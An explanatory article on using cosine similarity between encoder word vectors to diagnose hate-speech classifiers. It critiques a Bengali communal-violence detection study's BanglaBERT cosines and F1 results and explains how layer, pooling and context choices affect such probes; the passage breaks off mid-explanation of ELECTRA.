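# Cosine similarity as a test of whether language encoders separate in-group, out-group and violence terms

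## What the test compares and why anyone runs it

Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how nearly two vectors, or lists of numbers, point in the same direction. Researchers in language technology use it to compare words, because language models process words as vectors. Some developers of hate speech and incitement detectors use an encoder, a neural network that turns each piece of a text into a vector, to produce vectors for words such as "Muslim", "Hindu", "infidel" and "human". They then compute the cosine similarity of each pair and, if it is high, conclude that the model cannot tell the two words apart. This test is a cosine probe, which infers what a model knows about words from the similarities between their vectors. Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues (2025), in *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context*, used one to explain the errors of a detector for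 Bengali comments that incite communal violence, meaning violence between religious, ethnic or other communities that targets people for their group membership.

### Why a list of words is not enough

A detector has to label "We will burn the Hindu shops on Friday" differently from "We will visit the Hindu shops on Friday", because the first threatens a group and the second only mentions it. These two invented comments share seven of their eight words, including the name of the group. The word "burn" is not enough to decide the label, because a writer who opposes the threat can quote all of it: "They say 'we will burn the Hindu shops on Friday', and we must protect the owners".

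Replies that oppose harmful statements, known as counterspeech, often repeat the words they oppose. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply to it, and found that the reply repeats an unbroken run of 3.44 words from the statement on average. A hate speech classifier widely used at the time labelled 24% of the replies to hateful statements as hateful, and GPT-4, a far larger model, labelled 9% as hateful.

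Hate speech detectors can mislabel harmless text that names a group, even when it quotes no threat. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) define hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. They wrote 3,728 short English test cases in which the harmless sentences differ as little as possible from hateful ones, and trained two detectors, each on a different collection of labelled tweets. The first recognised 87.2% of direct threats against a group but passed only 20.6% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two Muslims", flagging the rest as hate. The second did better on the neutral sentences (58.7%) and worse on the threats (75.9%). Both failed on most sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", with 12.8% and 12.0% correct. These detectors are old, but when a group's name pushes a text towards the hateful label largely by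 itself, developers still have reason to look for a cause inside the encoder.

There is clear demand for working detectors in Bengali. Saha, Junaed and colleagues (2023), in *BLP-2023 Task 1*, set up a competition to classify Bengali texts by how strongly they incite violence, because hatred that religious and other groups spread on social media had led to physical attacks. Twenty-seven teams entered. But an encoder of the usual size has around 110 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, with no explanation of what each one does. Computing a cosine requires only two vectors and a line of arithmetic, without any labelled comments, which is probably a good part of its appeal.

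### From text to vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the encoder that many later ones build on. BERT first splits a text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is split into several. The encoder looks up each token's vector in a table and adds a vector for the token's position in the text. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers.

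The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. Each layer updates every token's vector using a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the text, both before and after it. The number of vectors stays the same. For example, in "We will burn the Hindu shops on Friday", the vector for "Hindu" contains no information about "burn" when it comes out of the table, but it can after the first layer.

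The layers produce contextual embeddings, which are vectors for a word in one particular sentence. Older methods such as word2vec produce static embeddings, with a single fixed vector for each word. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) gives the example of "dog" in two sentences, one about a dog running on a road and the other about a dog trying to get some bacon. A static method gives "dog" the same vector in both, while a contextual method gives it two different vectors. After adjusting for how close together all of a model's vectors lie, he found that a single fixed vector could account for, on average, less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual embeddings in every layer of the three models he studied. BERT's upper layers therefore have no single vector for "Muslim", so anyone running a cosine probe there has to choose or construct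 one.

The parameters get their values in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses plain text without labels. BERT's main pretraining exercise is to guess missing words. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes the procedure, which picks 15% of the tokens in a passage, replaces 80% of these with a blank and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. For every picked token, the network then assigns a probability to each entry in the vocabulary, using the words on both sides. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the original token, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Suppose the text is "The mob set fire to the ___ last night" and the missing word is "shops". The loss is 0.69 if the network gives "shops" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. Whatever the parameters encode about "Hindu"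 or "burn" comes from the sentences containing those words, since nobody supplies a definition of "Hindu" or a note that "burn" can be a threat.

BanglaBERT, the main encoder in the Bengali study, was trained with a different method, called ELECTRA. In *BanglaBERT* (2021), Bhattacharjee, Hasan and colleagues trained two networks together on 27.5 gigabytes of text from 110 Bengali websites. The smaller network filled in missing tokens, much as BERT does. The larger one then judged whether each token in the result was original or a substitute, so it never had to predict a missing word. Only the larger network is kept for later use. It has the dimensions of the smaller BERT, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) builds on BanglaBERT, adding further network layers to detect Bengali hate speech.

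Fine-tuning is the second stage, further training on labelled examples of one task, such as comments that annotators have marked as inciting or harmless. The developer places a small classifier, the head, on top of the last layer. In BERT the head takes one vector h, which belongs to a special marker at the front of every text, and multiplies it by a table of weights W with a column for each label. A function called softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

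y = softmax(hW)

Devlin and colleagues let this training change W and all the encoder's parameters. Jurafsky and Martin observe that small changes, often only to the last few layers, tend to be enough. Unless the developer freezes the whole encoder, the encoder in the classifier that makes the mistakes differs somewhat from the pretrained one, and cosines from the two may not match.

### The cosine of two vectors

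For two vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The numerator, u·v, is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors. The length |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of u. With u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2), the dot product is 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8, and both vectors have length √9 = 3. The cosine is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees.

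Multiplying v by ten raises the dot product to 80 and the length of v to 30, so the cosine stays at 0.89, because it depends only on direction. The dot product of u and w = (2, −2, 1) is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the two vectors are at a right angle and their cosine is 0. The cosine between u and its opposite, (−1, −2, −2), is −1.

The reason to expect cosine similarity to reflect meaning is the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words which occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the chapter on embeddings in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with counts of how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near other words in Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets the vector (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325). The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, and that of "cherry"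 and "information" is 0.018. These results are easy to understand because each position in the vectors stands for a known word. The 768 positions in a BERT vector have no such labels, and intuitions about what counts as a high cosine may not carry over from examples like this one.

### Group names and violence terms

An identity term is a word that names a social group or its members, such as "Hindu", "Muslim" or "immigrants". Whether it names an in-group or an out-group depends on the speaker. Berger (2021), in *The Out-Group in the In-Group*, describes the in-group as the group to which someone belongs and the out-group as one whose members the in-group excludes. "Muslim" can therefore name the in-group in one comment and the out-group in the next. Speakers also redraw the boundary. Berger recounts how the Islamic State argued that Muslims who opposed its caliphate should not count as Muslims,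 and how white nationalists cast out other white people as "race traitors". "Infidel" usually names an out-group, but which one depends on the speaker. The cosine similarity of two isolated words takes no account of a speaker, so it can compare identity terms but cannot show whether a model tracks who is "us" and who is "them" in a given comment.

A violence term is a word for physical harm or destruction, such as "kill", "burn" or "destruction". The word alone does not show who harms whom or whether the writer approves.

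A report that a model fails to separate in-group, out-group and violence terms may be based on any of three comparisons. One is between the names of two groups, such as "Muslim" and "Hindu". A model that really confused the two could misidentify who is under threat. That would be serious for a detector that has to report the target, but perhaps not very serious for one that only has to flag threats, since it should flag threats against either group.

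Khondoker and colleagues compared a group's name with a neutral word, one that names neither a particular group nor any harm. This comparison addresses a different worry. If the model treated "Muslim" and "human" as interchangeable, it might label a comment about people in general as a comment about religion.

Researchers compare a group's name with a violence term, such as "Muslim" with "kill", to test whether a model is prejudiced, that is, whether it associates one group with violence more strongly than others. A single cosine cannot show this, because it has to be compared with the cosines for other groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2025) makes a similar comparison without cosines. It counts the internal features, or recurring patterns of activity, that a model shows both for prompts about a religion and for prompts about crime, and scales the counts so that the average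 over five religions is 100. In Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, Islam scored 117 and the other four religions scored between 94 and 96.

### The inference from a high cosine to a wrong label

The argument that leads from the number to the classifier's mistakes goes as follows:

1. The cosine between the vectors of two words is high.
2. So the model treats the words as alike.
3. So it misclassifies texts that contain them.

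Khondoker and colleagues use the cosine similarity between religious and neutral words to explain why their classifier tends to confuse religious violence with non-communal violence.

A cosine is high only in comparison with the cosines of unrelated words in the same encoder. That baseline can be far above zero, a tendency researchers call anisotropy. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) reports that even unrelated texts get a large positive cosine, and that its size depends on the encoder. Inferring from a small angle that the network treats two words alike assumes that the remaining difference between their vectors doesn't affect what the network does next. The final step extends a conclusion about words to whole texts. The comments about burning and visiting the Hindu shops both contain "Hindu", so a detector that tells them apart must use something other than the distance between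 "Hindu" and another word in a list.

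## The Bengali study that blamed high cosine similarity

Khondoker and colleagues released their study in June 2025. Their detector had to recognise violent comments and sort them into four classes by target, and they tried to use cosine similarity to explain why it confused two of these classes. The study followed an undergraduate thesis on the same task by Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues (2024), *Computational analysis and detection of Bengali communal violent speech*. BRAC University's page *Abdullah Khondoker* lists the 2025 study among its lead author's preprints. The study does not seem to have received a published reply or a direct follow-up.

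### What the four classes contain

The comments come from an earlier paper, *Mapping Violence* (Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which gathered 30,000 comments from online spaces popular in Bangladesh and kept about 13,000 for labelling. Eight annotators with a background in social science labelled them, two to a comment, and consulted an expert when they disagreed. Khondoker and colleagues used a version with 12,791 comments. The annotators judged about 65% of these non-violent and gave them no label. The rest fall into four classes according to whom they attack.

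| Class | Whom the comment attacks | Comments in the original data |
|---|---|---|
| Religio-communal | A religious group, converts or non-believers | 1,221 |
| Ethno-communal | An ethnic group, such as the Rohingya or indigenous peoples | 208 |
| Nondenominational | People of a particular region, language or culture | 62 |
| Noncommunal | An individual, women, LGBTQ people, the state or a business | 3,128 |

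A "Noncommunal" comment is also violent, but its target is not a religious, ethnic or regional community. "Violent" is defined broadly and includes insults, false accusations and expressions of disgust. For example, Tasnim and colleagues class a comment that people who clicked the "Haha" reaction have dubious paternity as Noncommunal violence. In *BanDANGA*, an undated release of what appears to be the same corpus, Shihab and Tasnim count 4,459 violent texts, only 517 of which threaten harm, wish for it or call for it.

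A comment's label depends on its target rather than its vocabulary. Under the annotation guidelines, a comment asking Allah to punish the government for hanging militants is Noncommunal because its target is the government. If the same comment asked Allah to punish Hindus, it would be Religio-communal. Both versions contain the word "Allah", so a classifier has to identify the target to tell them apart.

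A comment's class depends on its target, so neither class corresponds to an in-group or an out-group. A call to deport Hindus and a sneer at Islamic teachers are both Religio-communal. Tasnim and colleagues asked annotators to consider the writer's own community where the text gave clues to it, reasoning that a generalisation about one's own group may not be hate speech. The writer's community can therefore determine whether a comment gets a label at all, but not which class it falls into.

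The two largest classes also overlap. Khondoker and colleagues hypothesized that a Noncommunal comment cannot also belong to another class, but Tasnim and colleagues had described the labels as overlapping, and Shihab and Tasnim count 146 texts with more than one. The sample record in *BanDANGA* is a comment about Hindus that was placed in both the religious class and the class for individuals, women and political targets. One annotator had chosen both classes, the other had chosen only the religious one, and a third person decided. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the texts overall, though this figure combines disputes about the target and disputes about the type of abuse.

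### The added comments and the three encoders

Sixty-two Nondenominational comments give a classifier very little to learn from, so Khondoker and colleagues tried several ways of generating more automatically. One was SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending existing ones. It turned a sentence about the police being afraid to shoot into "Doing this, doing this, it becomes." A paraphrasing model turned a remark that Bengalis are good at arguing into one that they are good at war.

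They then looked for real comments on YouTube and Twitter and in four public Bengali collections with 300,000 comments in total. A fine-tuned BanglaBERT picked out likely cases of communal violence, and people labelled these by blind vote. This added 1,794 entries: 1,073 Nondenominational, 508 Ethno-communal and 300 Religio-communal. The counts sum to 1,881, presumably because some comments have two labels. None of the additions was meant for the Noncommunal class.

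This filter may have biased the later comparison between encoders in BanglaBERT's favour. Communal comments that BanglaBERT failed to flag never reached the annotators. The team appears to have split the data into training and test sets only after adding the new comments. If so, the test set includes comments that BanglaBERT had already flagged as communal, an advantage the other two encoders did not have.

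Those two were BanglaBERT Large, which has more layers and parameters, and multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on text in many languages, including Bengali. The team fine-tuned all three on the enlarged data with the same settings, including a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

### How the classifiers scored

The study reports its results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of the comments deserving the label that receive it:

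F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tasnim and colleagues published the counts from their first attempt with BanglaBERT. Their test set had 2,558 comments, of which 260 were Religio-communal. The classifier gave that label to 278 comments and was right about 128 of them. Its precision was 128/278, or 0.460, its recall was 128/260, or 0.492, and its F1 was 0.475. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower one.

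A score of 0.4 is less impressive when a class is common. In the same test set, 605 comments were Noncommunal. A program that labelled every comment Noncommunal would have a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.38.

Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so the 62 Nondenominational comments count as much as the 3,128 Noncommunal ones. Khondoker and colleagues raised it from 0.35 in their first BanglaBERT run to 0.60 in their best single model, and to 0.63 with an ensemble in which five fine-tuned BanglaBERT models vote. Nearly all of the single model's improvement came from the two small classes. Nondenominational rose from 0 to 0.69 and Ethno-communal from 0.41 to 0.66, while Religio-communal fell from 0.49 to 0.47 and Noncommunal rose from 0.52 to 0.57. Tasnim and colleagues had already reached about 0.48 on Religio-communal and 0.54 on Noncommunal without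 any extra data. The confusion between these two classes persisted through everything the team tried on a single model, and Khondoker and colleagues set out to explain it with cosines.

### The fourteen pairs

The team chose words for the probe by looking at the most frequent words in each class. In the Noncommunal class, these were mostly general words such as "brother", "good" and "shame", and the team kept only two they considered meaningful, "human" and "Bangladesh". For the Religio-communal class they used seven: "infidel", "atheist", "religion", "Muslim", "Islam", "Allah" and "Hindu". They do not report how often "human" and "Bangladesh" occur in Religio-communal comments, so both may be common there too.

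Pairing each of the two with each of the seven gives 14 cosines per encoder, rounded here to three decimals.

| | "human": BanglaBERT | "human": Large | "human": mBERT | "Bangladesh": BanglaBERT | "Bangladesh": Large | "Bangladesh": mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infidel | 0.954 | 0.942 | 0.484 | 0.897 | 0.898 | 0.491 |
| atheist | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.605 | 0.928 | 0.923 | 0.420 |
| religion | 0.970 | 0.987 | 0.659 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.421 |
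| Muslim | 0.883 | 0.979 | 0.585 | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.527 |
| Islam | 0.963 | 0.936 | 0.615 | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.466 |
| Allah | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.544 | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.423 |
| Hindu | 0.918 | 0.968 | 0.615 | 0.937 | 0.962 | 0.561 |

In BanglaBERT, every pair of terms has a cosine similarity above 0.88, including "human" with "infidel" and "Bangladesh" with "atheist". mBERT's highest cosine is well below BanglaBERT's lowest. The averages over the 14 pairs can be compared with the three encoders' scores after fine-tuning on the enlarged data.

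| | BanglaBERT | BanglaBERT Large | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Lowest and highest cosine | 0.88–0.97 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.42–0.66 |
| Religio-communal F1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Religio-communal precision / recall | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.72 |
| Noncommunal F1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Noncommunal precision / recall | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.48 / 0.33 |

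### Do the cosines explain the scores?

Khondoker and colleagues call the BanglaBERT cosines "unexpectedly high". They infer that BanglaBERT represents the religious and the neutral words as similar in context, and that the classifier therefore labels Noncommunal comments as Religio-communal because "the model is tricked by the closeness in the vector space". They argue that even higher cosines made the problem worse for BanglaBERT Large.

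The explanation is plausible. The small classifier on top of an encoder receives only the encoder's output, so if "Muslim" and "human" really had nearly the same vectors, it would have less information to use. From BanglaBERT to BanglaBERT Large, the mean cosine rises and the Noncommunal F1 falls, as the explanation predicts. The study also blames annotation errors and the religious words in many Noncommunal comments.

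Their own numbers support the explanation less than this suggests. The mean cosine rises by only 0.02 from BanglaBERT to BanglaBERT Large, and about a third of that rise comes from one pair, "human" and "Muslim". Four of the 14 pairs have a lower cosine in the larger model: "human" with "infidel", "atheist" and "Islam", and "Bangladesh" with "atheist". The authors describe the similarity as higher in the larger model without mentioning these exceptions.

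They also report that the Noncommunal F1 fell by 0.16 compared with the best standard BanglaBERT model. But the two single models scored 0.57 and 0.35, a fall of 0.22. The gap between BanglaBERT Large and the ensemble, which scored 0.51, is 0.16, so they may have subtracted from the wrong row. The error doesn't weaken their argument, because the correct fall is larger.

The rise in the Religio-communal F1, from 0.47 to 0.49, is a harder problem. The precision and recall figures show that BanglaBERT Large found more of the Religio-communal comments but applied that label wrongly more often. It used the Noncommunal label sparingly but was usually right when it did. This could mean that it mistook Noncommunal comments for religious ones, as the authors believe. It could equally mean that training had left the larger model applying the Noncommunal label too rarely, in which case many of the missed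 comments may have received no label at all.

With different training, BanglaBERT's Noncommunal results were very close to the larger model's. When the team fine-tuned it on a mixture of paraphrased and newly collected comments, its precision was 0.68, its recall 0.22 and its F1 0.34. Across six training set-ups, its Noncommunal F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. The team discusses the cosines under the limitations of pretrained models, which suggests that they measured them before any fine-tuning. If so, all six classifiers started from an encoder with the same 14 cosines. Changing the training data and the class weights, which make mistakes on rare classes count for more, moved the score by up to 0.23, slightly more than the 0.22 gap between the two encoders. The study gives one result per set-up and no repeat runs, so it is hard to tell how much of either gap is chance.

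The results for mBERT fit the explanation worst. If high cosines caused the confusion, mBERT, with a mean cosine of 0.53, should suffer much less from it. But it had the lowest Religio-communal F1 of the three encoders, and its Noncommunal F1 of 0.39 was far below BanglaBERT's. Khondoker and colleagues notice this and suggest instead that an encoder trained on many languages misses the nuances of Bengali. They may well be right, but then an encoder can confuse the two classes without high cosines, and BanglaBERT's errors may also have another cause. For Religio-communal comments, the three encoders' F1 scores actually rise with the mean cosine.

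A comparison of three encoders could not establish that high cosine similarity lowers scores, even if the encoders with higher cosines had consistently scored lower. The encoders differ in size, training text, training method and vocabulary, and any of these could affect both the cosines and the scores.

### The comparisons that are missing

A similarity can be "unexpectedly high" only relative to a baseline, and the study includes no pairs of random words to provide one. It also includes no pairs from within a class, although the explanation holds only if "human" is about as close to "Muslim" as words from the same class are to each other. The cosines of "human" with "Bangladesh" and of "Muslim" with "Islam" would have begun to test this.

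Suitable control words for Bengali already existed. *Vacaspati* (2023) contains 600 word pairs from a Bengali grammar book, sorted into synonyms, antonyms, homonyms and dissimilar words. The paper counts a pair as similar if its cosine is above 0.5, a threshold chosen after trying values from 0.2 to 0.9. By that rule, all 14 pairs would count as similar in BanglaBERT and BanglaBERT Large, and 8 of the 14 in mBERT. But a threshold that works for one set of embeddings may not work for another. Running the dissimilar pairs through BanglaBERT would have shown whether a cosine of 0.94 is unusual for that model.

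The study also never compares "Muslim" with "Hindu", because both are on the religious side of every pair. If each word had a single vector throughout, the published numbers still limit that cosine. In BanglaBERT, "Bangladesh" is at an angle of 22.8 degrees to "Muslim" and 20.5 degrees to "Hindu". The angle between "Muslim" and "Hindu" is therefore at most the sum of these, 43.3 degrees, so their cosine is between 0.73 and nearly 1. That range doesn't show whether BanglaBERT separates the two groups.

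None of the nine words is a violence term. "Kill" and "destruction" appear only in a separate analysis of which words pushed the classifier towards a label, so the cosines don't measure how close any group's name is to words for harm in BanglaBERT. "Infidel" is the only one of the nine whose meaning marks people as outsiders, and the study compares it with "human" and "Bangladesh" but not with any group's name.

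The method is hard to reproduce. Khondoker and colleagues write that they compared "word vectors", but they do not state which layer the vectors came from, how they combined the vectors when the encoder split a word into several tokens, or whether they fed in each word alone or in a sentence. They describe embeddings as capturing meaning from context, yet they propose "contextual embedding" as a possible future improvement. BanglaBERT already produces contextual embeddings, so the proposal may mean that they gave each word one fixed vector, perhaps by feeding it in alone.

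The choice of layer could matter a good deal because BanglaBERT is an ELECTRA encoder. In *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?*, Rep, Dukić and Šnajder found that vectors from an ELECTRA encoder's last layer are markedly worse than those from earlier layers for judging how similar two sentences are. They tested sentences, not single words, but their result is a reason to check other layers before using the last one by default.

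How BanglaBERT splits words may also matter. *Assessing Gender Bias of Pretrained Bangla Language Models in STEM and SHAPE* (Arnob, Mahmud and Wasi, 2025) plots vectors from the same BanglaBERT for the names of professions in the arts, humanities and social sciences. Words that occur in BanglaBERT's training text lie far from those that do not. The paper also notes that uncommon borrowed words such as "pharmacist" break into too many fragments. "Muslim" and "Hindu" must be frequent in Bengali news, and "infidel" is probably rarer, but the study under discussion does not report how BanglaBERT split any of its nine words.

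## How a word is turned into the vector that gets compared

To get a contextual embedding for "infidel", a researcher has to choose a text that contains the word, decide how to combine the vectors if the encoder splits the word, and pick a layer. Each choice can change the cosine. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) lists 24 combinations of such choices and reports large differences in how well the resulting vectors did on tests of word meaning. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) examines ten ways of getting a word's vector from BERT to test for social prejudice and finds none consistently best across languages.

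### The word alone or in a sentence

The simplest method is to give the encoder the word by itself. The encoder adds a special marker at the start and another at the end, so "infidel" becomes three tokens if the vocabulary contains the whole word. The layers then have only the two markers as context.

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, call a lone word an unnatural input because the encoder probably never received one during pretraining. BanglaBERT's training texts averaged 304 tokens, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues. Because one-word inputs were rare in training, the encoder may handle "infidel" alone differently from the same word in a comment.

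Another option is to put every word into the same sentence. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, used a template that for "infidel" would read "What is the meaning of the word infidel?" In ten English-language tests of encoders and larger text-generating models, they compared this template with feeding in the word alone and with averaging the word's vectors over 50 sentences from the web. For each method, they trained a linear regression to predict 58 properties of words from the vectors, such as how pleasant or concrete people rate a word. They scored the regression by the share of variation it predicted, minus the share it predicted when they shuffled the ratings.

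Putting the word in a sentence raised the median score by 0.112 and helped with all 58 properties. The 50-sentence average scored highest, and the template scored almost as high. Tikhomirova and Wulff caution that a lone word's vector may still contain the missing information in a form that a linear regression cannot detect.

### How much one word's vector varies

With real sentences, the result depends on which ones the researcher picks. "Infidel" may be an insult in one sentence, part of a quotation in another and a historical term in a third. Ethayarajh measures how much a word's vector changes between sentences with a quantity called self-similarity, the average cosine between the word's vectors in n different sentences:

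SelfSim = 1/(n² − n) × Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(vⱼ, vₖ)

Here vⱼ is the word's vector in sentence j, at one particular layer. The sum counts every pair of sentences twice, so it has n² − n terms. Suppose "infidel" appears in three sentences and the cosines between its vectors are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The sum is 4.2, and dividing it by n² − n, which is 6, gives a self-similarity of 0.7. The self-similarity would be 1 if the word had the same vector in every sentence.

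Ethayarajh computed self-similarity in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 for words that occurred in at least five different sentences. He subtracted the average cosine of random words in the same layer to adjust for anisotropy. In all three models, the adjusted self-similarity was lower on average in the upper layers, so a word's vector there depends more on its sentence.

Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they don't have many meanings. Ethayarajh concludes that the variation in a word's vectors comes more from the variety of its contexts than from its number of meanings. "Muslim" has one main meaning, but it appears in sermons, news reports and insults, so its vectors may also vary a good deal.

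The cosine can also depend on whether the two words come from the same sentence. Ethayarajh found that in every layer of BERT, words in the same sentence were more similar on average than randomly chosen words. His measure compares each word with an average of all the words in its sentence, including itself, so it probably overstates the effect. Still, "Muslim" and "human" may have a higher cosine when they come from one sentence than from two unrelated ones.

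### Averaging over many sentences

Bommasani and colleagues collected many sentences containing a word and averaged the word's vectors, so that the result depended less on any one sentence. They tested the averages on 4,917 pairs of English words that people had rated for similarity or relatedness. They measured agreement between the cosines and the ratings with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

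The averages did substantially better than words fed in alone, and using more sentences improved them. On a set of 3,500 verb pairs, the smaller BERT's best score rose from 0.30 with a total of 10,000 sentences for all the words to 0.39 with a million. Word2vec's static embeddings scored 0.36.

Ten sentences per word may be enough for most purposes. Vulić and colleagues tested encoders in English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish, and found that a hundred sentences per word worked only marginally better than ten. In some tests, encoding the word without any sentence worked almost as well. When they matched English words with their Finnish translations, one set-up scored 0.486 with the word alone and 0.503 with ten sentences.

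Placing words in sentences helped multilingual BERT much more than it helped encoders trained on one language. If Khondoker and colleagues fed in their Bengali words without sentences, that may have degraded mBERT's vectors more than BanglaBERT's, which would make the two sets of cosines harder to compare.

Averaging also changes the size of the cosine. Suppose that all the vectors have length 1, that the average cosine between a vector for "infidel" and a vector for "human" is c, and that both words have an unadjusted self-similarity of s. With n sentences for each word, the cosine between the two averages is

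c / (1/n + (1 − 1/n)s)

The numerator of the cosine is the dot product of the two averages. The denominator is the product of their lengths, which is below 1 when the sentence vectors being averaged point in different directions and partly cancel out. If the cosine between sentence vectors is c = 0.5 for different words and s = 0.6 for the same word, the same encoder gives a cosine between averages of 0.50 with one sentence per word, 0.78 with ten and 0.83 with a hundred. A researcher who compares a cosine between averages with a threshold taken from single sentences could easily mistake this increase for evidence that the encoder confuses the two words.

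A word's average vector depends on how the word is used in the texts sampled. Vulić and colleagues took their English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, where "infidel" is unlikely to appear often as an insult. An average from those sentences may be a poor guide to the word's meaning in a threatening comment. Even with better sentences, the average combines uses of the word as an insult, in quotations and as a historical term, which a detector has to distinguish. Bommasani and colleagues leave open whether such averages reliably represent the model they came from.

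### Split words and special markers

When the encoder splits a word into several tokens, it produces a vector for each token. For example, slides for Stanford CS224u, a course on language understanding, show "kitten" split into "kit" and "ten". Suppose an encoder splits "infidel" into "infi", with the vector (3, 1), and "del", with the vector (1, 3), and that "human" has the vector (1, 0). The cosine between "infidel" and "human" is 0.95 if the researcher uses the first token, 0.32 if they use the last, and 0.71 if they average the two.

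Bommasani and colleagues found that averaging a word's pieces worked best for matching people's similarity ratings, but the best choice varies by task. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that the last piece did better than the first on 98% of its tasks about grammatical features of words. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) reports that the first piece is best for recognising names. The gap between first and last is larger in lower layers, and larger in languages with many word endings than in English.

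Bengali attaches endings to words, including group names. Khondoker and colleagues list the ten words that pushed their classifier most strongly towards the Religio-communal label, and "Hindu" and "of Hindus" are separate entries. The Bengali for "of Hindus" ends in "-der", as does one of the words for Muslims on the list. If the encoder splits off this ending, a probe that reads the last piece of each word compares "-der" with itself. Both pieces start from the same entry in the encoder's table, so their cosine could be high even if the encoder separates the two groups well. The fourteen published pairs use forms without this ending, but anyone extending the probe to other forms would have to account for it.

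A computer can store some Bengali letters in two ways that look the same on screen, and this difference can also affect the split. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore tell users to standardise their text with a particular program before BanglaBERT splits it into tokens.

The encoder also returns vectors for the special markers at the start and end, and a program that averages all the vectors will include them. This can greatly raise the cosine for a word fed in alone, because two of the three vectors then belong to markers. Suppose two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0, and both markers have the vector (2, 2). With the markers included, the averages point in the directions (5, 4) and (4, 5), and their cosine is 40/41, or about 0.98.

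In a real encoder, the markers' vectors also change with the word between them, so the effect is likely to be smaller than in this example. Vulić and colleagues found that leaving the markers out consistently gave better word vectors. Khondoker and colleagues do not report whether they left the markers out. Including them could have contributed to BanglaBERT's high cosines, though it would probably have raised mBERT's too.

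### Which layer to read

The lower layers usually give the best vectors for judging what words mean in general. Vulić and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over up to a hundred sentences and compared the cosines between words with people's similarity ratings, one layer at a time. In English, the rank correlation was 0.50 for the vectors entering the first layer, 0.51 after that layer and 0.39 after the twelfth. In Finnish, it fell from 0.47 after the first layer to 0.29 after the twelfth. Averaging several lower layers worked better than any single layer.

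The best layer also depends on the number of sentences. On the verb pairs, Bommasani and colleagues got the best results from BERT's first layer with 10,000 sentences and from its fourth with a million. Tikhomirova and Wulff looked at a wider range of properties and found that the final layer was not the best for any property in any model. They suggest that final layers reshape information to suit the pretraining task.

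Bommasani and colleagues also used cosines from different layers of BERT to compare words associated with Christianity and Islam with lists of professions and adjectives. The average size of these cosines rose steadily from layer 2 to layer 8, while the difference between the two religions' cosines stayed roughly constant. A researcher who looked only at the cosines for Islam could therefore report a much stronger association at layer 8 than at layer 2, even though the contrast with Christianity had hardly changed.

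In BERT's standard design, the classifier's head sits on top of the last layer but takes only the start marker's vector as input. The last-layer vector for "Muslim" therefore does not affect the label, and comparing it with other words' vectors may not explain the classifier's mistakes. The word affects the label through lower layers, where information from other tokens' vectors is added to the start marker's vector.

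### BanglaBERT's training and its last layer

BanglaBERT gives another reason to be careful with the last layer. The version that developers download is the discriminator, the larger of ELECTRA's two networks, which was trained to spot replaced words rather than predict missing ones. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) introduced this method in *ELECTRA* because it lets the network learn from every token in a text, not just the 15% that BERT has to predict.

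Take the text "The mob set fire to the Hindu shops last night". The smaller network, the generator, sees it with "Hindu" blanked out and might fill in "Muslim". The discriminator then reads the completed sentence and gives each token a probability D of being original:

D = sigmoid(w·h)

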